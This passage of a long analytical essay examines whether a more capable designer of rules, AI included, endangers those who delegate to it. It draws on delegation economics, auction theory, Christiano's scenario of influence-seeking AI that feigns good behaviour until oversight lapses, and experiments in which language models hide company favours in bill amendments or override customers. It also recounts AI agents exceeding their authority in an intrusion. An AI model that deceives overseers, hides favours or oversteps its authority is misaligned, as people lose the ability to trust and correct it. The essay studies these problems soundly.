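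Their argument has three parts. The first is that the institution must remember exactly what it is for. Written laws don't cover events their drafters didn't foresee, but an institution could store whole artificial minds that understood its purpose and ask them about new cases. It could guard against storage errors by keeping several copies and going with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about one time in 3,400, and the majority of five about one time in 100,000.

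The institution must also keep pursuing its goal. It would replace its human staff with AI systems that shared the goal, but those systems would have to keep learning as the world changed, and learning might change their goals. For important decisions, the institution could therefore run fresh copies of the original systems, brief them in different ways and compare their answers. In the extreme case, it could ban any philosophical inquiry that might change its mind.

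Finally, the institution must survive its enemies. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and arm it, it could spread copies of itself around the planet and watch for anyone building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues think it could then last for at least millions of years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of ending of about one in 1.4 million, compared with one in 28 for constitutions, which have a half-life of nineteen years.

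An institution like this wouldn't need the mutual fear that keeps law stable in Grace's account, and it would make the designer's first choice far more important. If an AI system had held to Guzmán's 1979 aims and commanded the army, it would have had no reason to accept the 2005 bargain. A capable designer could then make redesign as difficult as it liked.

Finnveden and colleagues don't think all stability is bad. People might want to protect basic rights permanently, or build an institution that only democratic votes or moral reflection could change. But whoever built it would have to decide who votes and what counts as reflection, and mistakes in those decisions could be permanent too.

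They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems would keep their goals. That is still the weakest part of the case four years later, since nobody has shown how to give a very capable AI system a goal reliably, let alone keep it fixed. Asking several copies also won't help if they all make the same mistake, as most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did. But those agents had been using the same channel, so we can't tell from the incident whether a fresh copy would have objected.

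Another assumption of the 2022 argument was that most of the world's powers would agree to build the institution. In later work on AI-enabled coups, Finnveden considers how a small group might take control of a country without such agreement.

### What would settle the question

Chile has accidentally set up a good test of whether rules or habits matter more. In August 2022 Congress lowered the threshold for all constitutional amendments to four-sevenths. In a Senate of 50, this cut the votes needed from 34 to 29 for the most protected chapters, but only from 30 to 29 for the others. If thresholds matter, amendments to the most protected chapters should become more common relative to the rest. If habit matters more, the balance should stay about the same, because the same country's habits apply to both sets of chapters. Amendments are rare, so an answer may take decades.

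To find out whom high amendment thresholds protect, researchers could take every entrenched clause in a large sample of constitutions and record who held power when it was written, who later blocked attempts to change it, and who lost as a result. Finding that the blockers were mostly the drafters' political heirs would suggest that entrenchment favors whoever held power first, while finding that they were mostly groups that had been weak at the start would suggest that it protects the weak.

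Researchers could already test part of the argument about AI on a small scale. They could give an AI system a goal, let it work and learn for several months, and regularly have fresh copies of the system and a few different models check whether its decisions still served that goal. If the system's aims drifted and none of these checks detected it, permanent institutions would look much harder to build than Finnveden and colleagues suppose.

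## Whether a more capable designer is a greater risk to those who delegate

If a designer could make its first choices permanent, delegating to the wrong one would be very harmful. Whether a more capable designer is more likely to be the wrong one is a separate question. A simple economic model of delegation helps answer it by separating what the designer knows from what the designer wants.

### The price of ignorance and the price of bias

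Suppose the skippers of the bay must set next year's quota on a scale from 0, meaning no fishing, to 1, the most the bay could sustain after a perfect winter. The right quota depends on how many young cod survived. The skippers don't know, so they think every point on the scale is equally likely to be right. Their loss is the square of the distance between the quota they get and the right one, so an error of 0.4 causes four times the loss of an error of 0.2.

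An economist has surveyed the bay and knows the right quota exactly. But her cousin owns the two largest boats, and she would like a quota higher than the right one by an amount b, which economists call her bias.

If the skippers decide for themselves, their best guess is 0.5, and they lose 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. If they let the economist decide, she always goes too high by b, and they lose b². Delegation therefore beats guessing when

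b² < 1/12, or b < 0.289.

With a bias of 0.2, the skippers lose 0.040 by delegating, which is less than half of what they lose by guessing.

They can do better by limiting her choice. The economist Bengt Holmström set out this kind of problem in 1984, and Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe the best limit for the case above, which is a cap at 1 − b. With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8. When the right quota is 0.5, the economist chooses 0.7, as she would have done anyway. When it is above 0.6, she wants more than 0.8 and has to settle for 0.8. In those cases the right quota lies between 0.6 and 1, so 0.8 is also what the skippers would have picked if they knew only that much. Their average loss falls to

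b² − (4/3)b³ ≈ 0.029.

The cap also lets them hire people whose bias would otherwise rule them out. An economist with a bias of 0.4 and no cap would leave them with a loss of 0.160, nearly twice the loss from guessing. A cap of 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.075, slightly less than the loss from guessing. Governments limit central banks similarly when they set the inflation target and leave only the interest rate to the experts. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that it is best to give the agent free choice within a range whenever the two sides' preferences are close enough.

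The skippers could instead ask the economist for advice and keep the decision, but she would exaggerate and they would discount what she told them. With a bias of 0.2, the most she can credibly tell them is whether the right quota is above or below 0.1. They then choose 0.55 or 0.05, and lose about 0.061 on average, more than if they had let her decide. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that delegating beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A vote on the finished draft may therefore leave voters worse off too, though Dessein's principal doesn't face the possibility of a disaster.

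### What more knowledge changes

Few economists know the right quota exactly. One with an imperfect survey and a free hand will choose her best estimate plus b, and the skippers will lose

b² + v,

where v is the average squared error of her estimate. A better survey reduces v and leaves b² alone. So as long as her bias stays the same and nobody restricts her choice, the skippers always gain from her knowing more. An economist who knows nothing is worse than no economist, because she guesses as badly as the skippers do and then adds her bias.

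This stops being true once the skippers choose the limits. Anesi and Seidmann proved that in Holmström's model, whenever delegation is worthwhile, the skippers could do even better by delegating to some less expert agent with the same bias.

For example, suppose the skippers allow only quotas from 0.2 to 0.4, or exactly 0.8. A fully informed economist with a bias of 0.2 chooses 0.8 whenever the right quota is above 0.4, so this is a bad menu to offer her. But suppose a different economist can't tell from her survey where the right quota lies between 0.2 and 0.6. In that range her best estimate is 0.4, so she wants 0.6, which is equally far from 0.4 and 0.8. If the skippers allow slightly more than 0.4, she chooses that over 0.8. The skippers' average loss is then about 0.019, compared with 0.029 with the fully informed economist under the best cap.

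Courts leave out middle options for a related reason. Anesi and Seidmann mention jurors who can't agree whether a killing was murder and are tempted to compromise on manslaughter. The judge tells them to convict of the lesser crime only if they agree that the defendant committed it.

The example of the ignorant economist is hard to apply, since the skippers would have to know exactly what she doesn't know. They might control this themselves by giving her only rough data. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, found that when the principal can limit the precision of the expert's information, Dessein's result reverses, and taking advice can be better than delegating the decision to a perfectly informed expert. An AI system able to infer the missing detail from other data would defeat this method.

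### Biases that grow, hide or escape

In the free-hand model, then, a more capable designer is worse for the skippers only if something else changes along with her knowledge, such as her bias being larger. Suppose an ordinary economist has a bias of 0.1 and a survey that removes half the uncertainty. The skippers lose 0.010 from her bias and 0.042 from her errors. A rival who makes no errors is a better choice unless her bias is above 0.227, more than twice the ordinary economist's.

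The skippers might also not know an economist's bias. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The average bias is then 0.2, but if they let her choose freely, they lose 0.080 on average. That is twice what they would lose with a bias they knew to be 0.2, because the loss grows faster than the bias. The best single cap falls from 0.8 to about 0.72, and even with it they lose about 0.044.

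*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* examines whether a principal in this position should offer agents different terms to sort them. If the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough, the same cap for everyone is best. Laussel and Long (2019) consider a voter who writes a constitution without knowing what future politicians will want, and conclude that the voter should impose a floor as well as a cap.

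All of these limits work only if the designer obeys them. The economist with a bias of 0.4, for example, is worth hiring only because of the cap. If she finds a way round it, perhaps by persuading the minister that this year is special, the skippers lose 0.160 instead of 0.075. They should hire her only if they think the chance of this is below about 10 per cent. More capable people are ordinarily better at finding ways round a cap, so the capability gap seems most dangerous here. The model also understates the damage, since the worst its economist can do is name too high a number, and it leaves out worse actions such as selling the bay.

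### Christiano's two failures

Some of the debate about AI is about whether these extra conditions are likely. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe that doesn't begin with one machine seizing power.

The slower part of Christiano's story comes from measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A system can find out which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying thousands of them, but it can't find out that way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police forces can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports. Christiano expected machine learning to speed up progress on easily measured goals more than on others. Legislation would get better at seeming to solve problems, and eventually it would do so by weakening people's ability to notice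 them. People would recognise some of these failures and repair the measures, until the system became too complicated to repair. They would also be getting richer for a while, so reasonable people would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

In the bay, the skippers might pay the designer according to the weight of cod landed this year. A mediocre designer will mostly increase landings through sensible management. A much better one will also find every way to raise this year's landings at the expense of later years. The bias created by the gap between her goal and the skippers' needs therefore grows with her capability, even though her goal stays the same.

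Christiano also worried about systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training rewards whatever performs well, and such a system will perform well because that is how it gets more influence. He didn't know how often training would produce these systems. He thought it might be often, since many different goals would lead to this behaviour, but that developers might also instil roughly the right goals before a system was sophisticated enough to pretend to have them.

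If people then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed nice, seeming nice would become the best way to gain influence. Anyone trying to weed out systems that only seemed nice would need to understand the situation better than those systems did. The systems would behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack left people unable to recover, and would then stop. An economist of this kind would hide a bias until a year when nobody could enforce the cap.

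### Hanson's twelve-year-old monarch

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that economists had studied this kind of problem extensively and had found nothing so alarming. Agents who know or do things that others can't see may earn more than it takes to hire them (agency rents), and their employers may get less of what they want. But Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If a job worth 100 loses 20 to agency problems, a job worth 200 would lose about 40, leaving the employer with 160 instead of 80. In Christiano's scenario, the losses would have to grow so much faster than the gains that people end up worse off than if they had never delegated.

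Hanson pointed out that economic models usually assume agents reason perfectly, yet still typically find modest rents and failures. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage the kingdom. It's far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer agents, and Hanson suspected the opposite. Anyone who says that AI is radically different should have to explain why.

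The example of a fishing captain shows how a rent arises and why skill can raise or lower it. A boat's owner gains £100,000 from a good catch and nothing from a bad one. He can't watch the captain at sea and can't fine her. Working hard costs her £1,000 in trouble and raises the chance of a good catch from 60 to 90 per cent. The owner has to promise her a bonus of at least £3,333 for a good catch, or she will do better by taking it easy. Her expected pay is then £3,000, which leaves her a rent of £2,000 after subtracting the £1,000 in trouble. Another captain can't easily win the job by asking for less, because on a smaller bonus she would take it easy too.

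| Captain | Chance of a good catch if idle | Chance if hard-working | Captain's rent | Owner's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 90% | £2,000 | £87,000 |
| Better only when she tries | 60% | 99% | £1,538 | £96,462 |
| Better even when idle | 85% | 95% | £8,500 | £85,500 |

The captain who is better even when idle outperforms the ordinary one at everything, yet the owner earns slightly less by hiring her. He can infer very little from her catch about whether she worked, so he has to offer a huge bonus to get her to work. He could offer no bonus and let her idle, but then he would make only £85,000. A smarter agent can therefore be worse for the person who hires her, even in a standard model with perfectly rational agents. Still, the owner loses only £1,500 out of £87,000, which is closer to Hanson's "limited and modest" than to an apocalypse.

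Hanson also listed conditions that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. Very capable AI systems could plausibly meet several of these conditions, so his own list already contained some of the explanation he asked for. He added that even severe agency problems wouldn't justify trying to solve them so long before anyone knew the details. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because companies already run thousands of agents.

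### What the economic models leave out

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined how the agency literature might apply to AI. They searched extensively and talked to several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists usually assume both sides are equally rational, or study a clever firm exploiting a naive customer. So Hanson was right that economists hadn't found cleverer agents to be worse, but few of them had studied the question.

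They also found that a small change in how effort affects results can change a model's best contract completely, as it does for the captains, so the models don't provide a general answer about the size of AI rents. In most of the models, courts enforce the contract and the principal knows every action open to the agent, so an AI can't cause a catastrophe by doing something nobody had thought of. Economists could add the unforeseen action, but the catastrophe would then follow almost directly from that assumption, and the hard question is whether the assumption is true.

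Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needed only ordinary rents, not unusually large ones, if AI systems saved them. Suppose AIs hold 1 per cent of all wealth and increase it by 10 per cent a year, while human wealth grows by 2 per cent. After 61 years the AIs own more than people do, although people are more than three times as rich as at the start. Agency models measure how much an agent can extract from a job but don't cover what the agent later does with the money.

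AI systems don't currently keep any wages, and Hanson and Christiano agreed that most of what the systems earn could go to their owners. The rent would be whatever a system held back, such as computing time used for its own purposes. Copying a system is easier than training another expert, so competition could keep the rents down.

Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that he had only said where the burden of proof lies, and that people can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any field that has theories. He added that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had every reason to model this if it explained many real failures. This is a fair point about ordinary employment, but it is weaker for gaps in ability much larger than those between employers and employees, since economists had no such cases to explain.

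### Child kings and clever viziers

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong addressed Hanson's example of a monarch with three historical cases. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle and protector deposed him within three months, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. The third case, the Guangxu Emperor of China, fits less well because, although he came to the throne as a small child, he was 27 when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

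Armstrong thought Hanson's conclusion was comfortable because he had looked only at economics, where strong courts punish agents who go too far. In politics, agents have often betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it. Hanson's argument would then depend on whether institutions or rivals could restrain very capable AI systems. The economic literature takes such restraint for granted.

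One reader objected that a list of child rulers deposed by their advisers proves little, because advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. The advisers of a child and of an adult are probably about equally wise, so the useful comparison is how often each kind of ruler is deposed. If the rates are similar, a wider gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser doesn't seem to matter much. Armstrong replied that he had meant the examples to show a kind of failure that the economics literature rarely lists.

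History Today's *Minor Monarchs* counts nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium who succeeded before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500, and says that a child's succession did not inevitably lead to instability. The rules of succession also seem to have mattered. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states from 1000 to 1800 and found that fewer lost their thrones where the crown passed to the eldest son. It argues that the elite had more reason to stay loyal when it knew who would reward it after the king's death, and that a young heir had time to wait for the throne. This evidence partly supports both Armstrong and Hanson, since rulers were in danger from the people around them, but a good institution reduced the danger without making those people any less clever.

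Political economists had modelled the danger of competent subordinates before Hanson wrote. In the model in *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011), a competent vizier is better at telling which plotters are worth joining, so a weak ruler may prefer a mediocre vizier who stays loyal. Punishment doesn't solve the problem, because a ruler must survive a betrayal to punish it.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* reaches a similar result in a model where subordinates who have lost their jobs may find work under the next ruler. In the model, less competent subordinates are more loyal, and dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent ones and lose power sooner.

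These theories are about dictators, who can't be sued or voted out, but they describe the step missing from the quota model. The economist's knowledge of cod helps the skippers, but her knowledge of when the cap will fail helps only her. Like the competent vizier, Christiano's influence-seeking systems know when a betrayal would succeed and behave well until then.

### AI agents with something to gain

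Researchers have begun to put AI systems in the agent's position. A comment under Hanson's post describes an early experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), who gave language models a simple online shopping task in which the shopper's interests conflicted with the customer's. Agents based on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes overrode what the customer wanted. The older GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour more subtly to how much the customer could see, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to what it had learned in training. On this small test, the more capable model was less opportunistic in one respect, but still didn't serve the customer reliably.

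Both models are long out of date, and neither could have found a way around a serious restriction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could, and they exceeded their authority even though they knew its limits. We can't determine from a single incident whether newer systems overstep more readily than older ones would have with the same skills and opportunity.

Even a good comparison of two models could mislead if it measured only how often each exceeds its authority per task. Suppose an older model does so in one task out of 100 and handles 1,000 tasks a day, while its successor does so in one out of 1,000 and handles 50,000. The successor oversteps a tenth as often per task, but 50 times a day instead of 10. Each breach may also do more harm, because people trust the successor with more and it can carry a bad plan further.

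### What would settle the question

Historians could settle the argument about child monarchs by comparing how often ministers and relatives removed child and adult rulers under the same rules of succession. The sample is small, so only a large difference would show. If a fifth of adult rulers were removed, records of a hundred child monarchs would be enough to detect a removal rate of a third among children, but not a quarter. It would also help to record how able each regent was, since Hanson asked about choosing a cleverer regent.

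For AI systems, researchers could run the quota model as an experiment. They would simulate a bay in which they knew the right quota, give successive models from the same developer the survey data, and ask each to set the quota hundreds of times. The model would have a stake in larger catches in only some runs. The average amount by which it set the quota too high would measure its bias, and the scatter around that average would measure its ignorance. The researchers would then add a cap, leave a way round it that only a skilled system would find, and count how often each model used it. Some runs would have to look like ordinary work, in case the newer models behaved better when they recognised a test.

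If the scatter shrank from one model to the next while the bias and the escapes stayed the same, Hanson would be right about these systems, and the skippers should use the newest one. If the bias or the escapes rose enough to cancel the gain in accuracy, the skippers would do better with an older model or their own guess.

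## Whether people can check a design they could not have made

The researchers in such an experiment would know the right quota and could measure each model's errors, but the skippers would see only the quota proposed to them. In the regress, the sceptic assumed that people who can't write good rules can't recognise them either. If that is wrong, the skippers can check the economist's rules and worry less about the economist.

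### Finished answers and missing clauses

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number nobody had managed to factor, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Cole later said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone who could multiply could check them in an afternoon. A sudoku may take an evening to solve, but a child can check a finished one by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Readers can also often follow each step of a mathematical proof that they could not have come up with themselves.

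The skippers can check some things about a quota just as easily, such as whether the shares add up to 100 tonnes and what the economist's cousin would get. But they care more about whether anyone could use the rule to kill more than 100 tonnes. To check that, they have to consider everything any skipper might do, including things nobody has thought of yet. Sudokus raise a similar problem. To check a newspaper's promise that a puzzle has only one solution, somebody has to rule out every other way of filling in the grid, which a finished grid doesn't do.

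Careful reading would not reveal a flaw like high-grading. The original quota left out fish thrown back into the sea, but nothing in it was false or inconsistent. A reader would notice the omission only by imagining what skippers do when nobody is weighing their catch.

However, once someone has found a loophole, it's easy to demonstrate. A single skipper who explains how he lands only large cod has shown that the quota fails, and the others can understand him without knowing any fisheries science. It is therefore much easier to check a claim that a rule is bad than one that it is good, which helps anyone who has a reason to look for faults. AI systems could help find them. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, found that commercial models and the stronger open-source ones could spot ambiguities and exploit them. A designer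 could use this skill to leave gaps deliberately, and a critic could use it to point them out, though there may still be a gap if the critic finds nothing.

### Rules that people can see are safe

For some rules, a proof can cover every possible move. Suppose the government uses sealed bids to sell one licence to fish the bay. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so economists call this a second-price auction. It is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by bidding more or less than the licence is worth to them.

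Suppose the licence is worth £100,000 to one skipper. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bids £110,000 instead of £100,000, this changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is between those amounts, and then she pays more than the licence is worth to her. If she bids £90,000, this changes the outcome only if the best rival bid is between £90,000 and £100,000, and then she loses a licence she could have bought for less than it is worth to her.

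The proof that bidders in a second-price auction should bid what the item is worth to them takes three sentences, but people often don't work it out for themselves. *Shengwu Li, Obviously* (2016), a blog post by the economist Shengwu Li's adviser, notes that participants in experiments bid both above and below that value. They do better in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, although the two auctions should produce the same result. People generally know to stop bidding when the price passes their own value.

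*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a stricter standard that separates the two. A strategy is obviously dominant if, when a player first departs from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. Rules are obviously strategy-proof if every player has an obviously dominant strategy.

In the ascending auction, suppose the price has reached 60 and the skipper plans to leave at 100. If she stays, at worst she gains nothing, which is also what she gets by leaving now. Once the price passes 100, staying can only lose her money or gain her nothing. In the sealed auction, an honest bid of 100 also gains her nothing at worst, but a bid of 110 at best gains her nearly 100, if nobody else bids much. To see that 110 is still no better than 100, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. Li proved that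 obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that people can recognise as safe without this kind of reasoning.

These rules also require less trust. *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2021) explains that they work under weaker assumptions about the designer's ability to make binding promises. The skipper in the ascending auction needs to know that she can leave whenever she likes and that the winner pays the current price. She doesn't have to believe anything about how the operator handles other bids.

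Li's standard rules out many useful methods. Suppose each skipper owns a mooring and some want to swap. Everyone points to the owner of the mooring they like best. Whenever the pointing forms a closed circle, the skippers in it trade moorings and drop out, and the rest point again. Nobody can gain by lying, but according to the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), no obviously strategy-proof procedure gives the same results once there are three or more people. Methods that match two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners generally fail the standard too. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) mentions the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs as one of the real markets economists have redesigned. Graduates who can't follow a proof about their best strategy have to trust what others tell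 them about it.

A rule can also meet the standard and still be hard to use. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (2024) gives the example of chess. If White can always win, then every winning strategy for White is obviously dominant, but finding one may take far more foresight than any person has. Another approach gives participants an algorithm that confirms that honesty is safe. According to *Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations* (2017), such algorithms exist only for limited cases and may be too slow to be practical.

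People could ask a more capable designer to search for good rules that are also easy to check. But even an obviously strategy-proof rule can be unfair. For example, a rule that gives the licence to the economist's cousin whatever anyone bids passes Li's test, because nobody can gain by lying when the bids don't count.

### The invented bid of 99

Even a fair rule may let its operator cheat. Suppose the bids in the second-price auction are 100 and 80, so the winner owes 80. The operator, who alone has seen both bids, tells her that the other bid was 99 and collects 99. She knows only her own bid and the price, so she can't tell this from an auction in which someone really bid 99. The loser can't detect the cheating either, because he is told only that he lost.

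In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a mechanism credible if its operator can't profit from breaking the rules in ways that no single participant would detect. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, so she knows exactly what she owes.

The ascending auction is also credible, even though the operator could pretend somebody else is still bidding. Suppose the licence is worth nothing to him, and he knows only that each bidder is equally likely to value it at anything from 0 to 100. When one bidder drops out at 80, leaving one other, he can sell to her for 80. If he instead invents a rival and pushes the price to 90, there is an even chance that she will drop out before then, leaving the licence unsold, so he can expect only 45. A fake bid would raise his expected revenue at prices below 50, but an auction designed to raise the most money would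 start at 50. The operator of the sealed auction faces no such risk, because he has already seen the bid of 100.

Akbarpour and Li proved that an auction that raises as much money as possible can't have all of the properties in this table:

| Auction | Everyone bids once | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

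They call this a trilemma. Their proof covers auctions in which only the winner pays and bidders value the item independently of one another.

Anyone who insists on an operator who can't cheat therefore has to accept either guesswork or a slower auction. In a first-price auction, a skipper who values the licence at 100 wants to bid just above her best rival, so she has to guess his bid and may be tempted to spy on him. An ascending auction avoids the guessing but takes longer. Akbarpour and Li note that some internet advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, which leaves no time for several rounds. They think credibility matters most when bidders don't know each other's identities or want to keep their bids private.

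People seem to change their behaviour when an operator could cheat. Dianat and Freer (2021), in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, ran laboratory auctions in which a volunteer acted as the seller and kept the money. When the seller could tamper with a second-price auction, most bids fell between the theoretical predictions for second-price and first-price auctions. The bidders were partly protecting themselves against an inflated price, so the auction lost its main attraction, honest bidding.

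The trilemma is harsher when the seller has private information about her own costs. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that even the best first-price auction then stops being credible, though the ascending auction still works. Cryptography eases the trilemma by helping with speed. In a design by Matheus Ferreira and Matthew Weinberg, bidders submit locked bids they can't alter, then unlock them. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), under certain conditions on how much bidders value the item, this design is credible and strategy-proof, and it raises the most money. It takes two rounds, and most skippers would have to trust experts about the cryptography. But many independent experts can examine a standard method that thousands of auctions use, which is easier than watching every operator.

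Credibility restrains the operator but not the designer. The economist could draft an ascending auction open only to boats longer than 15 metres, knowing that her cousin owns the only two. The skippers would spot this at once, because the length limit is written into the rule. A better drafter might find wording that has the same effect without attracting attention.

### Favours hidden in legislation

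Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, tested whether language models could hide which company a change to a bill was written to benefit. They matched each of 936 bills from the US Congress with between 4 and 12 companies it might affect, giving 4,439 pairs. For each pair, one model wrote an amendment that served a stated public purpose but secretly benefited the company. A second model read the amendment and descriptions of all the companies matched with the bill, then tried to identify the one that would benefit most. If it succeeded, the first model could revise the amendment up to twice.

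In the main tests, the same model played both parts. The second model identified 43 to 84 per cent of the beneficiaries from the first drafts, depending on which model was being tested. It identified far fewer after the revisions, as the results for three sizes of the model Qwen show. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Size | Identified from first draft | Identified after revisions |
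|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 45% | 31% |
| 14 billion | 61% | 36% |
| 72 billion | 84% | 41% |

Guessing at random would have identified about 21 per cent. The larger models were better at finding favours, but they also improved more at hiding them. The revisions didn't greatly reduce how often the amendments benefited the companies as intended. With the largest model, the rate fell from 96 to 84 per cent. Ten people reviewed 100 of the cases and judged 83 per cent of the planned benefits to be substantial.

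A more capable checker helped. When the largest Qwen model examined amendments by the 14-billion-parameter version, it identified 75 per cent of the beneficiaries before the revisions and 48 per cent after. The published version of the study, *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2025), again reports that revising the wording raised the success rate of deception by up to 40 percentage points.

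These models are now old and weak, and the experiment gave the checker two advantages that a legislator wouldn't have. The checker was told that there was a hidden beneficiary, and it had a list of at most 12 suspects. Since every amendment had a hidden beneficiary, the results also don't show how often the checker would accuse an honest drafter. Suppose one amendment in 20 has a hidden beneficiary, and a checker catches 80 per cent of those but also wrongly accuses 20 per cent of the honest ones. About five in six of its accusations would be false.

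Favours may be easier to find in evidence outside the text. The University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* describes a study that compared what lobbying groups asked for with what a Senate committee wrote. Groups that had donated to members of the committee got about 41 per cent of their requests into the chairman's draft, compared with 22 per cent for other groups. Senators were also four times as likely to propose an amendment that a group wanted if they had received money from it or its lobbyist. Some groups may have donated to senators who already agreed with them. Still, readers can use a list of requests and donations to choose which clauses to check, even if the wording looks innocent.

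### Weaker judges and stronger advocates

People could also have another AI system explain what is wrong with a draft. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge, hoping that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for one answer and may take questions from the judge.

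Experiments published in 2024 had mixed results on whether debate helps judges. It helped considerably in tests by Akbir Khan and colleagues, where judges could not see the text they were asked about. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also ran tests in which judges saw everything the debaters saw, where the benefit was smaller and less consistent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges were less accurate with a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, than after a debate. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), in one of the 2024 experiments judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. This suggests that it may be risky to rely on a very capable designer's own account of its rules.

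More recently, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of contest between an AI system and a weaker overseer. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in ability, but the overseer's chances fell in every contest as the system it oversaw got stronger.

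In Elasky and colleagues' experiments on programming and logic problems, one model proposed an answer, a second (the critic) agreed or objected, and a weaker model (the judge) decided whether the answer was right. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models they tried, where the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic.

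A single objection provided nearly all of the benefit. The useful objections gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail. The skipper who explains high-grading likewise gives people judging the quota something specific to check.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific subjects. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share who answered correctly from 41 to 58 per cent. A single adviser made no significant difference, with 51 per cent right before and 49 per cent after. These results are modest, since each question had two possible answers and guessing would get about half right. Combining several people's answers, with more weight given to the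 confident ones, raised accuracy after the debate to 65 per cent.

Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. In one set of tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, possibly by chance. The AI judges also discussed cases in panels of seven. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 9 per cent of the time. With a mixture of models, the figures were 11 and 28 per cent, so the independence of judges matters here, as it did among the guards.

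In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but slightly worsened the stronger judges' results. The method could work poorly for checking laws, because two advisers who would both gain from a bad clause would have no disagreement to work through.

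All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up. Nobody can look up whether a quota shares the cod fairly, and nobody has a complete list of the clauses missing from a law.

### Raz and the test of results

The skippers might look at what happens under the rules instead of trying to judge the rules themselves. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that authority is normally justified if people are better guided by it than by their own judgement in doing what they already have reason to do. In the quota model, an economist with a small enough bias passes this test, because the skippers lose less by following her than by guessing.

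On Raz's account, someone can have authority over one person or subject and not another. In his example, a villager who has lived beside a river all his life may not be subject to the government's authority over how to conserve it. Similarly, skippers who have good reason to avoid the northern end of the bay in March might be right to ignore an economist who tells them to fish there.

Raz added that deciding the matter correctly must be more important than deciding it for oneself. This condition fits estimating the number of cod in the bay better than deciding who may fish there, so it partly answers Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?" In a 2006 article, Raz also argued that people must be able to find out whether an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck. His account therefore still requires people to check the authority, but they can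 check how well it has served them instead of following its reasoning.

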